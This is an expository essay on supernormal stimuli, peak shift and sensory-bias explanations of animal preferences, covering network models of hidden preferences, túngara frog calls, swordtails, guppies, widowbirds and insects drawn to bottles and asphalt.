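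Staddon's argument is testable because it links the shape of an animal's preference to its surroundings. A species that regularly meets objects too large to be its eggs, and is harmed by accepting them, should respond less strongly as objects get larger than its eggs.

### Small networks with hidden preferences

In 1993, Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak offered a reason why the response keeps rising. In two papers, they used small artificial neural networks to model receivers. In these networks, a grid of input cells represents the retina. Each cell multiplies its signal by a number called a weight and passes the result on. The signals eventually reach an output cell, whose activity represents the strength of the response.

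India Environment Portal's *Turning on the sexually fastidious female* describes Enquist and Arak's network model of mate choice. The inputs represented male birds with tails of various lengths, and the output represented a female's response. Enquist and Arak trained the network by mimicking natural selection, favouring strong responses to long-tailed males and weak responses to short-tailed ones. They found that a system selected to recognise a signal inevitably develops biased responses to some forms of it. Some exaggerated males, unlike any used in training, drew a stronger response than familiar ones. Enquist and Arak called these biases hidden preferences because they have no effect until a suitable stimulus appears.

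A much simpler network shows how this can happen. Suppose the retina is a column of ten cells and the output is the weighted sum of their signals. A long tail lights four neighbouring cells and a short tail lights two, and either can fall anywhere in the column. Over many views, long tails light each cell more often than short ones do, so selection favours a positive weight for every cell. If every weight is 1, a long tail scores 4, a short tail scores 2, and a six-cell tail that the network has never been shown scores 6.

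Now suppose that the tail always begins at the top cell. During selection, no tail lights cells five to ten. Their weights therefore have no effect on recognition, so mutation can push them up or down. The network still has hidden preferences, but chance determines whether a six-cell tail scores higher or lower than a four-cell tail.

### Objections to the networks

Marian Stamp Dawkins and Tim Guilford objected in 1995 that such simple networks might not behave like the recognition systems of real animals, in which case the networks' biases could not establish general principles of perception. They also doubted that the networks' response to exaggerated signals closely paralleled peak shift or supernormal responses. They accepted that more sophisticated neural networks capture known properties of real visual systems, but objected to sweeping claims based on one-dimensional models with few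 units.

The complaint matters for the ten-cell retina because whether it responds more strongly to longer tails depends on where the modeller lets the image fall. It would also stop doing so if the output cell responded to, say, the ratio of tail to body.

Bullock and Cliff (1996), in *Modelling Biases and Biasing Models*, found this kind of sensitivity in a later model by Enquist and Arak (1994), which was meant to explain why so many animal signals are symmetrical. Its network had 147 inputs, from a seven-by-seven retina with red, green and blue receptors at each point, and 15 cells between the inputs and the output. It had to distinguish a five-by-five coloured pattern, shown in nine positions and four orientations, from distractors. The network and pattern evolved together, and the patterns became bright and symmetrical. Enquist and Arak concluded that symmetry could be a by-product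 of having to recognise objects from different angles.

Bullock and Cliff rebuilt the model and got the same result in 20 runs. The original turned patterns only in steps of 90 degrees, but real objects are not limited to those angles, so Bullock and Cliff then used steps of 22.5 degrees. The patterns that evolved were closer to a single uniform colour. When they began with perfectly symmetrical patterns, the networks did not preserve them. The networks preferred uniformity, but the coarse steps had partly hidden this and made it look like a preference for complex symmetry.

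The preference for bright colours survived the change, but it may have been an artefact of how the program handled mutations. Whenever a mutation pushed a colour value outside the permitted range, the program reset it to the nearest limit. Bullock and Cliff noted that this made extreme values less likely to change, which could account for the bright colours by itself. They thought similar flaws would affect other evolutionary simulations built this way. However, their experiments dealt with symmetry, so they didn't test the 1993 result on long tails.

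Arak and Enquist answered critics in 1995. With two colleagues, they made a broader case in *Spectacular phenomena and limits to rationality in genetic and cultural evolution* (Enquist, Arak and colleagues, 2002), using a simulation that didn't depend on the design of a neural network. In the simulation, a reactor, such as a female bird, decides how much effort x to invest when an actor, such as a male, is present. The actor gains x and the reactor gains x − x², so the reactor does best at x = 0.5. Actors can mutate to a new appearance. Reactors have a separate response to each appearance, and these responses can also mutate.

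When actors had only one possible appearance, reactors settled at an effort of 0.5. With more, actors repeatedly found an appearance that drew more effort than was good for the reactor. Selection then reduced the response to that appearance, but by then another one drew too much effort. Selection couldn't prevent this because it doesn't act on responses to appearances that no actor is using. Suppose the responses to ten unused appearances have drifted to random values between 0 and 1. On average the highest will be about 0.91, and an effort of 0.91 would earn the reactor only 0.08, compared with 0.25 for an effort of 0.5.

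This answers the objection about unrealistic networks, since the simulated reactors contain no network. But if every response drifts independently, a smaller or duller unfamiliar appearance is as likely to be effective as a larger or brighter one, so the simulation no longer predicts gulls' consistent preference for larger eggs.

Enquist and colleagues themselves pointed out that no real animal could store its responses in this way. A thousand receptors that are each on or off can produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns, far more than any brain or genome can store. So an animal has to base its response to a new pattern on its responses to other patterns, and the direction of its hidden preferences depends on how it does this.

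### What the sense organs add

In *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, Ghirlanda and Enquist tried to derive that rule from how sense organs respond to stimuli. They represent a stimulus as a list of each receptor's activation, from 0 to 1. To find the overlap between two stimuli, they multiply each receptor's two activations and add up the products. They predict that an animal will respond most to the stimulus whose overlap with the rewarded stimulus most exceeds its overlap with the unrewarded one. The "rewarded" stimulus can also be one that evolution has favoured responding to.

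In a simple example, a light activates one receptor while unchanging surroundings keep another at 0.5. The rewarded light activates the first receptor to 0.6 and the unrewarded light to 0.4. A test light that activates it to s overlaps with the rewarded stimulus by 0.6s + 0.25 and with the unrewarded one by 0.4s + 0.25. The difference is 0.2s, which keeps rising past s = 0.6 until the receptor can respond no further. The difference between Spence's bell curves cannot keep rising in this way, because both curves fall to zero far from their centres.

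Changing the colour of a light instead activates some receptors more and others less, while total activation hardly changes. The overlap with the rewarded colour therefore falls as the colour moves away from it, and the same rule gives a response curve with a peak. The peak shifts if the unrewarded colour is close to the rewarded one. Ghirlanda and Enquist did not have to assume either curve, since both follow from how receptors react.

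Experiments support the contrast. In 1975, Huff and colleagues trained rats to respond to a noise of 78 decibels and not to one of 87, or the other way round. In both groups, responding rose from the unrewarded level to the rewarded one and kept rising beyond it, so the rats trained to respond to 78 decibels responded most to the quieter extreme. Pigeons that had learned to respond to a 1,000-hertz tone but not to silence, however, responded most at 1,000 hertz. Silence overlaps equally with every tone, so it does not shift the peak.

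The herring gulls preferred lighter dummy eggs, and the male graylings preferred darker models. Both preferences fit the same pattern, although the gulls did not reliably prefer pure white to darker shades.

Size, the feature that mattered most to the gulls, is harder to explain. A large egg covers more of the retina than a small one, so it might count as more intense. But *Asymmetrical Generalization of Length in the Rat* describes rats that were trained with a 50-centimetre black panel and then responded more strongly to a 100-centimetre one. If a long panel is a short panel with something added, the rats should have responded equally to both, because the added part had never been paired with a reward. The overlap rule has the same problem unless the animal has seen the rewarded object from many positions, as in the ten-cell retina, so that the object has already stimulated the receptors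 under the added part.

The tilt of a line is another difficulty. Lines at different angles overlap only around their centres, yet animals trained on one angle produce the same smooth response curves as animals trained on a colour. Ghirlanda and Enquist acknowledged that their rule couldn't explain this.

### Open-ended and peaked preferences

A preference is peaked if the response falls again at high values, and open-ended if it keeps rising. Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj (2005), in *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution*, describe peak shift as a "directional, but limited" preference, so it is peaked. The explanations differ on where a response should start to fall.

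| Explanation | Where the response should turn down |
|---|---|
| Spence's subtraction | A short way past the rewarded value |
| Staddon's one-sided errors | Only where oversized objects start to cause costly mistakes |
| A network that adds up its inputs | Nowhere, though the response levels off once the image fills the retina |
| Independent drift, as in Enquist and colleagues | No consistent place |
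| Ghirlanda and Enquist's overlap, for colour or pitch | At or slightly past the rewarded value |
| Ghirlanda and Enquist's overlap, for intensity | Nowhere, though the response levels off when the receptors reach their limit |

Testing these predictions requires a wide range of values. Bose and colleagues tried to cover such a range with *Neolamprologus multifasciatus*, a small cichlid fish of Lake Tanganyika that shelters and breeds in empty snail shells. In natural shells, length, width and the size of the opening increase together, so the researchers scanned one shell and printed plastic replicas that varied each feature separately. In each trial, a fish had 20 hours to choose among seven replicas, ranging from three standard deviations below the natural average to three above. The researchers tested 80 fish, 20 for each feature, nearly all of them four times.

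The average preferred value was 2.6 standard deviations above the mean for overall size, 2.1 for length and 1.4 for the width of the opening. Fish also chose intact shells over damaged ones. Bose and colleagues call these preferences open-ended, but the highest value on offer was 3 standard deviations above the mean, so the experiment couldn't distinguish an open-ended preference from one that peaks at 4. Three standard deviations above the mean length is about 61 millimetres, and the longest of 113 natural shells measured 60. The experiment therefore shows that the preference extends to the edge of the natural range but, as Bose and colleagues recognise, doesn't test shells beyond it.

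The size of the fish may also have contributed. The captive males averaged 36.5 millimetres and the females 30.1, whereas wild males rarely exceed 30 and wild females 21. Larger fish preferred exaggerated shells more strongly, so wild fish may prefer shells closer to the average.

The fish also chose between a normal right-coiled shell and its mirror image, which almost never occurs in the lake. Of the 34 that chose, 28 took the normal one, so novelty alone doesn't make a shell attractive.

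Experiments on people show that the cause of a preference can't be identified from the preference alone, even when it is truly open-ended. Livesey and McLaren taught 32 volunteers to press one key for a slightly yellowish green and another for a slightly bluish green, then tested them on 15 hues. At first, accuracy was highest a few steps beyond the training colours and lower at the extremes, much as in Hanson's pigeons. Later in testing, accuracy rose all the way to the extremes. In a second experiment, the early peak appeared in people who couldn't put the difference between the two greens into words. Livesey and McLaren infer that people begin by judging similarity and, once they notice a rule such as "yellower means left", switch to that rule, which works for any hue it describes, however extreme.

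An earlier experiment by Jones and McLaren is hard to reconcile with the overlap model, which should best describe people who rely on similarity rather than a rule. Jones and McLaren trained people on two brightness levels, a case where the model predicts that the response continues to rise. People who had enough training to find the rule showed that pattern. After half as much training, most people couldn't identify the rule, and their accuracy peaked near the training values.

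### Whether supernormality and peak shift are the same thing

Biologists traditionally used "supernormal" for inborn responses and psychologists used "peak shift" for learned ones. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed experiments from both fields and found no difference in principle. The same patterns occurred in insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, for light and sound, in feeding and other behaviour, and for inherited and learned responses. In both fields, responses peaked close to familiar stimuli when the total amount of stimulation stayed constant and only its arrangement changed. When the amount itself changed, responses often kept rising as it increased or decreased, and responses to new stimuli exceeded those to familiar ones by much more.

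Some behaviour is hard to assign to either category. Young zebra finches learn to tell the sexes apart by their parents' appearance. Males later prefer mates whose beak colour differs from their mother's in the direction away from their father's. This looks like peak shift, with the mother as the positive stimulus and the father as the negative one, but it develops as the bird grows up and affects whom it courts.

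Ross-Smith suggests treating peak shift and supernormality as ends of a continuum, based on how much the response depends on experience. She also reports an argument that they are distinct because peak shift can only exaggerate existing features, while supernormality can also cover new ones. The white stripes on the red rod are a new feature, since exaggerating an ordinary gull's bill would not produce stripes.

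The similarity that Ghirlanda and Enquist found between learned and inherited responses is good evidence that both follow the same regularities, but weaker evidence that they share a mechanism. Their explanation leaves open whether nervous systems have general properties that produce these curves or evolution has only a few ways of dealing with unfamiliar stimuli.

Inherited preferences are also hard to treat as peak shift in practice. In the laboratory, the experimenter chooses the unrewarded stimulus. For an inherited response, researchers have to work out which stimuli ancestral animals benefited from ignoring, and they can easily pick one that fits the explanation. Ghirlanda and Enquist suggest that for the ringed plovers of 1937, which preferred white eggs with black spots to their own, this stimulus was the brownish-grey ground around the nest. If so, the preferred eggs exaggerate the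 contrast between a real egg and the ground.

This choice of unrewarded stimulus at least leads to testable predictions. Plovers should prefer a normal egg to a plain, ground-coloured one, and the plain egg to a dark one with pale spots. Koehler and Zagarus did not try those eggs, so their results can't show whether the predictions are correct.

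## Sensory bias and mate choice since 1982

Unlike a gull's preference for giant eggs, a female bird's preference for long tails can make long tails more common, because the males she chooses pass the trait on to their sons. Darwin proposed in 1871 that female choice had produced ornaments such as the peacock's tail, which seem to lower a male's chances of survival. Most biologists doubted this explanation for the next century.

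Andersson (1982), in *Female choice selects for extreme tail length in a widowbird*, reported arguably the first experimental support for the idea. The male long-tailed widowbird of the Kenyan highlands is black, with a tail about half a metre long, while the female is dull and short-tailed. According to Knowledge (XXG)'s *Long-tailed widowbird*, Andersson sorted 36 males into nine groups of four with similar tails and territories. In each group he cut one male's tail to about 14 centimetres and glued the pieces onto another male, lengthening its tail by about half. The other two males were controls: one received only coloured leg rings, and the other had its tail cut and glued back at its original length. Andersson said in an interview, in Sridhar (2017), *Revisiting Andersson 1982*, that he added the second control because he worried that cutting and gluing might itself affect the birds.

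Females nest in the male's territory, so Andersson searched the grass every week and counted nests. The males had not differed significantly before the operations, according to Stanford's *Sexual Selection*, but afterwards those with lengthened tails gained the most new nests. Males with shortened tails held their territories as long as the others, which counts against the idea that long tails serve mainly to intimidate rivals.

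The nest counts show where females settled, but Andersson had no DNA tests to identify the chicks' fathers. He also points out that such a brief experiment could not reveal why females prefer long tails.

### Two accounts of where a preference comes from

One explanation is that a preference evolved because the signal indicates quality. If only healthy males can grow long tails, and their young inherit good health, females that prefer long tails will have healthier young. The preference then spreads with those young. Michael Ryan, a biologist at the University of Texas who has studied frog calls since the 1970s, accepts that this happens, but notes in *Sexual Selection and the Animal's Mating Mind* (Ryan, 2023) that its estimated effect in nature is relatively small.

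The other account is sensory bias, in which a female's preference existed before the signal and results from how her senses or brain work. Grether (2010) argues that we should expect such biases because selection acts on the same sensory systems in several contexts at once. For example, a female uses the same eyes to find fruit and to look at males, so selection for finding fruit can affect which males she prefers. The hidden preferences in Enquist and Arak's network models are another possible source of bias. In what biologists call sensory exploitation, a male that happens to develop a trait fitting the bias mates more often, and the trait spreads.

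Sensory bias and health signalling can both be true of one species at different times, since a signal that spread by exploiting a bias may later come to carry information about health. The two accounts differ on whether the preference existed before the trait. A preference that evolved because a tail indicates health cannot be older than the tail, whereas sensory bias requires it to be older. The preference also cannot be older than the trait in Ronald Fisher's runaway process, in which the two spread together because offspring inherit both.

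### Reading the order from a family tree

Preferences don't fossilise, so biologists infer their age by comparing living species. Suppose males of species A have an ornament that males of its closest relative, B, lack. Males of C, whose line split off before A and B separated, lack it too. An experimenter attaches the ornament to some B males, and B females prefer them.

The simplest history, meaning the one with the fewest evolutionary changes, is that A's ancestors gained the ornament after they split from B's, since B and C both lack it. Females of A and B share the preference, so the same reasoning suggests that both species inherited it from a common ancestor that lived before the split. In this history, the preference is older than the ornament.

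| History | Changes needed |
|---|---|
| Preference arises before the split, ornament arises in A | 2 |
| Both arise before the split, B loses the ornament | 3 |
| Both arise in A, preference arises separately in B | 3 |

Species C shows whether having or lacking the ornament came first. If C males also had the ornament, an early gain followed by a loss in B would require two changes, the same number as two separate gains, and the tree would no longer favour a late origin. Testing C's females helps to date the preference, but the argument can hold without that test.

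The history with the fewest changes needs only one fewer than its closest rival, and counting changes treats them all as equally likely. An ornament that attracts predators may be easy to lose, and because it mainly endangers males, females could keep the preference long after the ornament has gone. In that case the second history may be the likeliest. Preferences can change too. Endler and Basolo (1998) reject the assumption that sensory biases stay fixed, because neural systems keep evolving as environments change.

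### The túngara frog's chuck

The best-known test concerns the túngara frog, a small species of the American tropics whose males call at night in groups. The call starts with a whine that falls from about 900 to 400 hertz in 0.4 seconds. A male can add one or more chucks, which are much shorter sounds with a richer mix of frequencies. The whine alone attracts females, but according to Ryan a single chuck makes a male about five times as attractive.

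In 1990 Ryan and three colleagues argued that male frogs exploit a bias towards lower-pitched calls that females already had, a claim Ryan looks back on in Sridhar (2017), *Revisiting Ryan et al. 1990*. The basilar papilla, the organ in the frog's ear that handles high frequencies, responded best at about 2.13 kilohertz in later measurements, while the upper peak of the males' calls was at about 2.55 kilohertz. Females prefer the lower chucks of larger males, which are closer to the frequency the ear responds to best. The Colorado dwarf frog, a relative whose males make no chucks, has an ear tuned to nearly the same frequency, about 2.23 kilohertz. Ryan's group concluded that the tuning came before the chuck and could not have evolved because of any information the chuck carries.

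The tuning may explain why females prefer a low chuck to a high one, but it doesn't show that females liked chucks before males made them. To test whether the preference came first, Ryan and Stanley Rand added three túngara chucks to the Colorado dwarf frog's whine in 1993. Female dwarf frogs preferred the altered call to their own males' normal call. The dwarf frog thus seemed to match species B, with the preference but not the trait.

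Ron (2008), in *The evolution of female mate choice for complex calls in túngara frogs*, challenged this conclusion. He caught females of three species whose males don't chuck, including dwarf frogs from the same population, and placed each between two speakers. One played the call of her own species, and the other played the same call with one chuck added. Ron combined his results with those from earlier experiments.

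| Females tested | Do their males chuck? | Chose the call with a chuck |
|---|---|---|
| Túngara frog | Yes | 3,135 of 3,662 |
| *E. petersi*, Yasuní | Yes | 13 of 15 |
| *E. petersi*, Puyo | No | 15 of 22 |
| *E. petersi*, La Selva | No | 11 of 18 |
| Colorado dwarf frog | No | 11 of 20 |
| *Physalaemus enesefae*, from a related genus | No | 12 of 27 |
| An unnamed species, "sp. D" | No | 6 of 19 |
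| *E. randi* | No | 5 of 19 |

Only the females in the top two rows significantly preferred the chuck, and they are the ones whose males make it. *E. randi* females significantly preferred the call without the chuck. Ron reconstructed the history of the preference on a family tree and found that the genus's common ancestor probably lacked it. The chuck and the preference also appeared to have evolved together, as expected if the chuck indicates a male's quality or if the two spread by Fisher's process.

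Ron suspected that the number of chucks explained the conflicting findings on the dwarf frog. One chuck adds 29 per cent to the energy of its call, but three nearly double it, and frogs tend to prefer more energetic calls. If he is right, the females tested in 1993 had a sensory bias towards energetic calls in general, and the first male to add a chuck would have gained much less from it than the three-chuck test suggests.

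These samples are large enough to rule out a strong preference but not a moderate one. A test of 20 females would give a significant result about 93 per cent of the time if 85 per cent of females preferred the chuck, but just over 60 per cent of the time if 75 per cent did. For the main reconstruction, Ron counted every non-significant result as an absence of preference, including those from Puyo and La Selva, where most females chose the chuck.

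A second reconstruction, which used the percentages themselves, put the preference at 53 per cent in the ancestor of the whole genus and 81 per cent in the ancestor of the branch that includes the túngara frog and *E. petersi*. Ron accepts that the preference may have evolved before the chuck within that branch, provided the branch's ancestor did not already have chucks.

Ron had data on females for only about half the species in the genus. When he filled the gaps at random, the probability that the genus's ancestor had the preference averaged 0.485, so the data no longer favoured either side. He thought this made it unlikely that data from more species would restore support for the original claim, but the untested species could still affect the result. The dwarf frog dispute doesn't decide the issue, because the tree still didn't support an ancestral preference when he replaced his own result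 with the 1993 one.

Ron's study also shows why the ear's tuning is not enough to predict a choice. The basilar papilla responds to sounds above about 1.5 kilohertz. The dwarf frog's plain call has 38 per cent of its energy in that range, compared with 13 per cent for the call with a chuck from Yasuní. *E. randi* females avoided a chuck that should have stimulated their ears more, so whether a chuck is attractive must depend partly on how the brain processes it.

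### Swords on fish that have none

There are similar doubts about swordtails, small freshwater fish of the genus *Xiphophorus* from Mexico and Central America. The males have a long, sword-like extension of the tail fin, and females prefer longer swords. Males of the closely related platyfish have no sword. In 1990, Alexandra Basolo attached artificial swords to male platyfish and found that platyfish females spent more time with these males than with males without them.

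In *The Phylogenetic Distribution of a Female Preference*, Basolo (1996) concluded that the preference for swords must have evolved before swords did, because on the traditional family tree the platyfish lineage split off before swords appeared. She added that the sword must have been an advantage from the start.

By then a new evolutionary tree had put the argument in doubt. Meyer, Morrissey and Schartl (1994), in *Recurrent origin of a sexually selected trait in Xiphophorus fishes*, used DNA to work out how the species were related and found that the sword had appeared and disappeared repeatedly. The ancestor of the genus more likely than not had a sword. If so, platyfish females may have inherited their preference from ancestors whose males had swords.

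Later evolutionary trees have strengthened this objection. In *Comprehensive phylogenetic analysis of all species of swordtails and platies* (2013), Kang, Schartl and colleagues also concluded that the sword arose in the genus's ancestral lineage and that some species later lost it. In *Recurrent evolution of small body size and loss of the sword ornament* (2024), Preising, Gunn and colleagues used whole genomes to identify a further loss among the northern swordtails. Repeated losses cast doubt on the count of changes above, which assumes that losing an ornament is no easier than gaining one. Kang and colleagues also found that one swordtail species arose by hybridisation. It inherited genes from two branches, so no single tree fully describes its history.

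Basolo responded by testing a related fish from outside the genus, *Priapella olmecae*, whose males have no swords. In 1995 she reported that the females also preferred males of their own species with artificial swords. This largely avoids the objection, because a preference shared with *Priapella* would be older than *Xiphophorus*, however often swords evolved and were lost within that genus.

But not all relatives share the preference. Basolo (2002), in *Female discrimination against sworded males in a poeciliid fish*, tested *Heterandria bimaculata*, a more distant relative in the same family, and found that females preferred males without swords. Sword length did not affect their preference. Basolo suggested that existing biases can sometimes work against a new trait. The preference for swords may have arisen after the *Heterandria* line split off, or that line may have lost it. In either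 case, the preference could still predate the sword, but the argument that it did would depend heavily on *Priapella* and on the assumption that *Priapella*'s ancestors never had swords.

### Orange fruit and orange guppies

The frog and fish experiments show little about what purpose a bias served before males exploited it, but a study of guppies proposes a specific one. Female guppies in many populations prefer males with larger or more intensely orange spots. Males need carotenoid pigments from their food to colour the spots, and parasites dull the colour, so orange could indicate how well a male feeds and how healthy he is. If females preferred orange for that reason, their preference should vary with how scarce carotenoids are, but an earlier study of wild populations in Trinidad did not find the predicted pattern.

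Rodd, Hughes and colleagues noticed guppies in Trinidad competing for orange fruit that fell into their streams. In *A possible non-sexual origin of mate preference* (2002), they reasoned that if the mate preference for orange began as a taste for such food, both sexes should be attracted to orange objects unrelated to mating. At eight sites they laid small painted discs on the stream bed, one at a time, and watched each for five minutes. Adult females pecked at the orange disc 117 times, the red one 68 times, and the green, black and yellow discs 13 times in total. Adult males pecked 91 times, 88 of them at orange or red.

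The researchers then tested 149 laboratory-bred guppies descended from six wild populations. The fish had eaten food of several colours, so they were unlikely to have learned that orange meant food. Females from populations that pecked more at orange discs also preferred orange males more strongly. The pecking rate accounted for 94 per cent of the differences in mate preference between populations, and even the males' pecking accounted for 74 per cent.

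Those percentages rest on only three independent comparisons, although the study covered six populations. The populations came in pairs, two from each of three rivers, and the researchers subtracted each river's average to allow for genetic differences between rivers. This left each pair with two values of equal size and opposite sign, so each pair counts as one comparison. With three comparisons, a correlation at least as strong as the females' would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time. For the males' correlation, the figure is about 14 per cent, which is too high to treat the correlation as reliable.

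In a separate population, at Tripp Trace, females pecked eagerly at orange discs but apparently had no preference for orange males. An attraction to orange can therefore persist without a mate preference, so mate choice is unlikely to have created it. But the attraction to orange objects doesn't automatically make females prefer orange males.

Rodd and colleagues compared their results with four criteria that Basolo and John Endler had set for a pre-existing bias. Females must choose mates by the trait and have a sensory or neural bias in the same direction, and guppies meet both criteria. The trait must also be recent and the preference ancestral. Testing these two criteria requires a family tree, which nobody had yet drawn for this purpose. Evidence from related species was mixed. Females of two species preferred males of their own species that had an unusual orange spot, but in *Poecilia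 picta*, whose males normally have orange spots, females showed no sign of choosing mates by them.

### Showing that a preference is a by-product

Even a reliable tree would not settle whether a mating preference is a by-product of natural selection on the females' senses. In *Sensory bias as an explanation for the evolution of mate preferences* (2005), Fuller, Houle and Travis distinguished this claim from another that biologists also call "sensory bias", that males evolve signals that suit the females' senses. There is plenty of evidence that males do this. To support the by-product claim, researchers need to show that the genes behind the preference also affect something useful outside mating, such as finding food, and that selection on that other use, rather than on the choice of mates, has mainly shaped the preference.

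This is a harder test than the family tree, which can show that a preference is older than a signal but not why the preference exists. The guppy study partly meets it. The fish were raised in the same laboratory conditions, so the populations probably differed in their attraction to orange for genetic reasons, and other work has found that guppies' sensitivity to colour is heritable and responds quickly to selection. But mate choice could also have shaped the females' interest in orange discs, and comparing populations can't separate the two influences. A more direct test would be to breed guppies for stronger pecking at orange and check whether the females' preferences in males change too.

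### People who agree with frogs

Researchers can also separate a preference for a signal from the information it carries by testing receivers who have no use for that information. James, Woolley and colleagues (2026), in *Humans share acoustic preferences with other animals*, played pairs of animal sounds to 4,196 people online and asked which they liked more. The 110 pairs came from 16 species of insects, frogs, birds and mammals, and earlier experiments had shown which sound in each pair the animals themselves preferred.

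People agreed with the animals 54.0 per cent of the time, a result on the border of statistical significance. Agreement rose to 56.4 per cent when the animals preferred one sound by at least two to one, and to 59.5 per cent when they preferred it by at least three to one. People also answered 51 milliseconds faster on average when they chose the sound the animals preferred.

The effect is small, but people who heard a pair twice made the same choice only 63 per cent of the time. If people were equally unsure about every pair, even someone whose taste matched the animals' perfectly would have agreed with the animals only about 75 per cent of the time.

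People and other animals agreed most clearly on lower-pitched frog calls and on sounds with additions such as trills, clicks and chucks. A person gains nothing from knowing whether a male frog is healthy, so information about his quality can't explain why people like his chucks. UT Austin's *Which Mating Call to Choose?* quotes Ryan, who took part in the study, as attributing the agreement to sensory properties that people share with other animals.

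Nobody has identified those properties. James and colleagues found no single acoustic feature that predicted the choices of both people and animals. Across all the pairs, animals tended to prefer brighter or shorter sounds, while people preferred lower ones. People also preferred the songs of zebra finches that had grown up without a tutor, whereas the finches prefer learned songs. These results also do not show when any preference arose, because humans and frogs could have inherited a bias from a common ancestor or acquired similar ones separately.

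Frogs also do not share every human preference for sounds. UT Austin's *Publications*, a list from Ryan's laboratory, includes a 2014 experiment in which female túngara frogs showed no preference for the combinations of notes that people find harmonious. It also includes a 2024 study in which females discriminated against the calls of males infected with a fungal disease, so a túngara call can carry information about health even if its chucks first became attractive for another reason.

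### Preferences for traits outside the natural range

A sensory bias can be older than the trait it favours without making females prefer a supernormal stimulus. When a female túngara frog chooses a call with a chuck, she chooses a sound that every male of her species can make. If her ancestors liked chucks before any male made one, the sound was then outside the natural range, but it has long been a normal part of male calls. The orange spots of male guppies are just as familiar to the females that prefer them.

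In the widowbird experiment, by contrast, females preferred tails half as long again as usual, which were probably longer than any they had met. But the experiment doesn't show whether the preference existed before long tails did. Selection for choosing healthy mates within the natural range of tail lengths could have left females with a preference that continues beyond it, as in Staddon's argument about gulls' eggs.

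A 2002 study by Pryke and Andersson found that females of a short-tailed widowbird species have a bias for long tails. Ron lists the study among the evidence for sensory exploitation. The bias extends beyond the tails these females normally see, and it could be older than the extreme tails of related species, though establishing its age would require a family tree.

Swords on platyfish and chucks in dwarf frog calls are also outside the range of what females encounter in nature, but they are new features rather than exaggerations of old ones. The white stripes on the red rod that gull chicks pecked were a new feature too. A preference for a sword or a chuck doesn't show that females would favour ever longer swords or ever more chucks.

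Ryan describes tests in which female túngara frogs chose between calls with the same whine but different numbers of chucks. The ratio between the numbers of chucks explained 84 per cent of the variation in how strongly females preferred the call with more, while the absolute difference explained 12 per cent. Females therefore find it harder to choose between five and six chucks than between one and two. This follows Weber's law, a rule from the study of human perception that the smallest noticeable difference grows in proportion to the size of the stimulus. Frog-eating bats, which find their prey by its calls, compared chucks in nearly the same way, so the pattern is probably not specific to choosing a mate.

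Ryan calls proportional comparison a cognitive brake on exaggeration, because as signals grow, a male must outdo his rivals by more and more to seem equally superior. If widowbirds judge tails this way, adding 25 centimetres to a 50-centimetre tail is as impressive as adding 50 to a 100-centimetre tail. This slows the signal's growth, but females would still prefer the longer tail, so any limit would have to come from elsewhere, such as the burden on the male of carrying it.

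## When the preference harms the chooser, and whether evolution corrects it

A female widowbird that chooses a male with an unusually long tail may lose nothing by it. The gulls that retrieved giant dummy eggs probably wasted some effort, but the experimenters were studying choices and mostly didn't measure their consequences. A strong response counts as a failure only if it interferes with the goal it normally serves, and much of the evidence of such harm comes from animals responding to things people have built or thrown away.

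Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, defined an ecological trap as a case where animals choose poor habitat because of cues that used to indicate good habitat. An evolutionary trap extends this idea to any decision, including what to eat and whom to mate with. Later writers often use a stricter definition, which appears in a 2013 review by Robertson, Rehage and Sih. Robertson and Blumstein (2019) reserve the term for the most severe mismatches, in which animals can prefer the option that is worst for their survival or reproduction.

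An insect that prefers asphalt to water loses more eggs than one that can't tell them apart. Suppose each inspects ten surfaces before laying, nine of them water and one asphalt. The insect that can't tell them apart loses her eggs one time in ten. The one that prefers asphalt loses them every time, and adding more ponds won't help her. Only the second insect is responding to a supernormal stimulus. To distinguish the two cases, researchers must offer both surfaces together or measure the response gradient.

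### Beetles on beer bottles

In September 1981, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw male jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded beer bottles near Dongara in Western Australia. Australian Geographic's *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle* explains that the males fly a metre or two above the ground looking for the large, flightless females. Gwynne and Rentz set out four of the squat bottles on open ground. Within half an hour two had attracted beetles, and six males mounted bottles in all, according to KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name of a beetle* (2013). All six stayed until the researchers removed them. Another male stayed on his bottle while ants bit his genitals.

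The bottles were dry, so beer was not attracting the beetles. In *Beetles on the Bottle*, Gwynne and Rentz (1983) suggested that the males were responding to the colour of the glass and to light reflected from its small bumps.

A male that stays on a bottle fathers no young and risks attack by ants. But the test offered only bottles, so it can't show whether males prefer a bottle to a female or mistake one for the other. Their refusal to leave suggests a preference, though a male might also stay because mating with a bottle never reaches its normal end. The test also didn't measure how many matings the population lost.

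### Mayflies that lay eggs on roads

The evidence on mayflies is much better. They spend most of their lives in water as larvae, then emerge as short-lived adults that mate in swarms and lay their eggs on the water's surface. In *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads*, Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998) studied six species that swarmed and mated over a dry road beside a mountain creek near Budapest, then laid their eggs on the asphalt. A female carries 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and all eggs laid on asphalt die.

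Kriska and his colleagues suspected that the cause was polarised light, meaning light whose waves vibrate mostly in one direction. Water and smooth, dark asphalt both reflect light that is partly polarised horizontally. They laid sheets of different materials on the road and counted the mayflies that landed on a 10-centimetre square of each in 30 seconds. The table gives totals from 24 such counts of one species on an evening in May 1997.

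| Surface | Brightness, compared with foil | Polarisation | Landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 23% | 55% | 651 |
| Matt black cloth | 24% | 9% | 29 |
| Aluminium foil | 100% | 3% | 12 |
| Matt white cloth | 100% | 3% | 2 |

The plastic and the black cloth were equally dark, and the test surfaces were equally warm, so neither darkness nor temperature can explain the difference. When the researchers held the plastic upright, which made the polarisation vertical, the mayflies ignored it.

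Kriska and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish that the light from asphalt is a supernormal stimulus. They called it one because it is more evenly polarised than light from a rippling creek, but they never tested the road against the creek. The road also had open sky above it and warmer air, which prolonged the swarming by about 15 minutes. At the angle they used, light from dry asphalt was 31 per cent polarised, near the bottom of the roughly 30 to 80 per cent range for natural water. Smooth asphalt can polarise light far more strongly at other angles.

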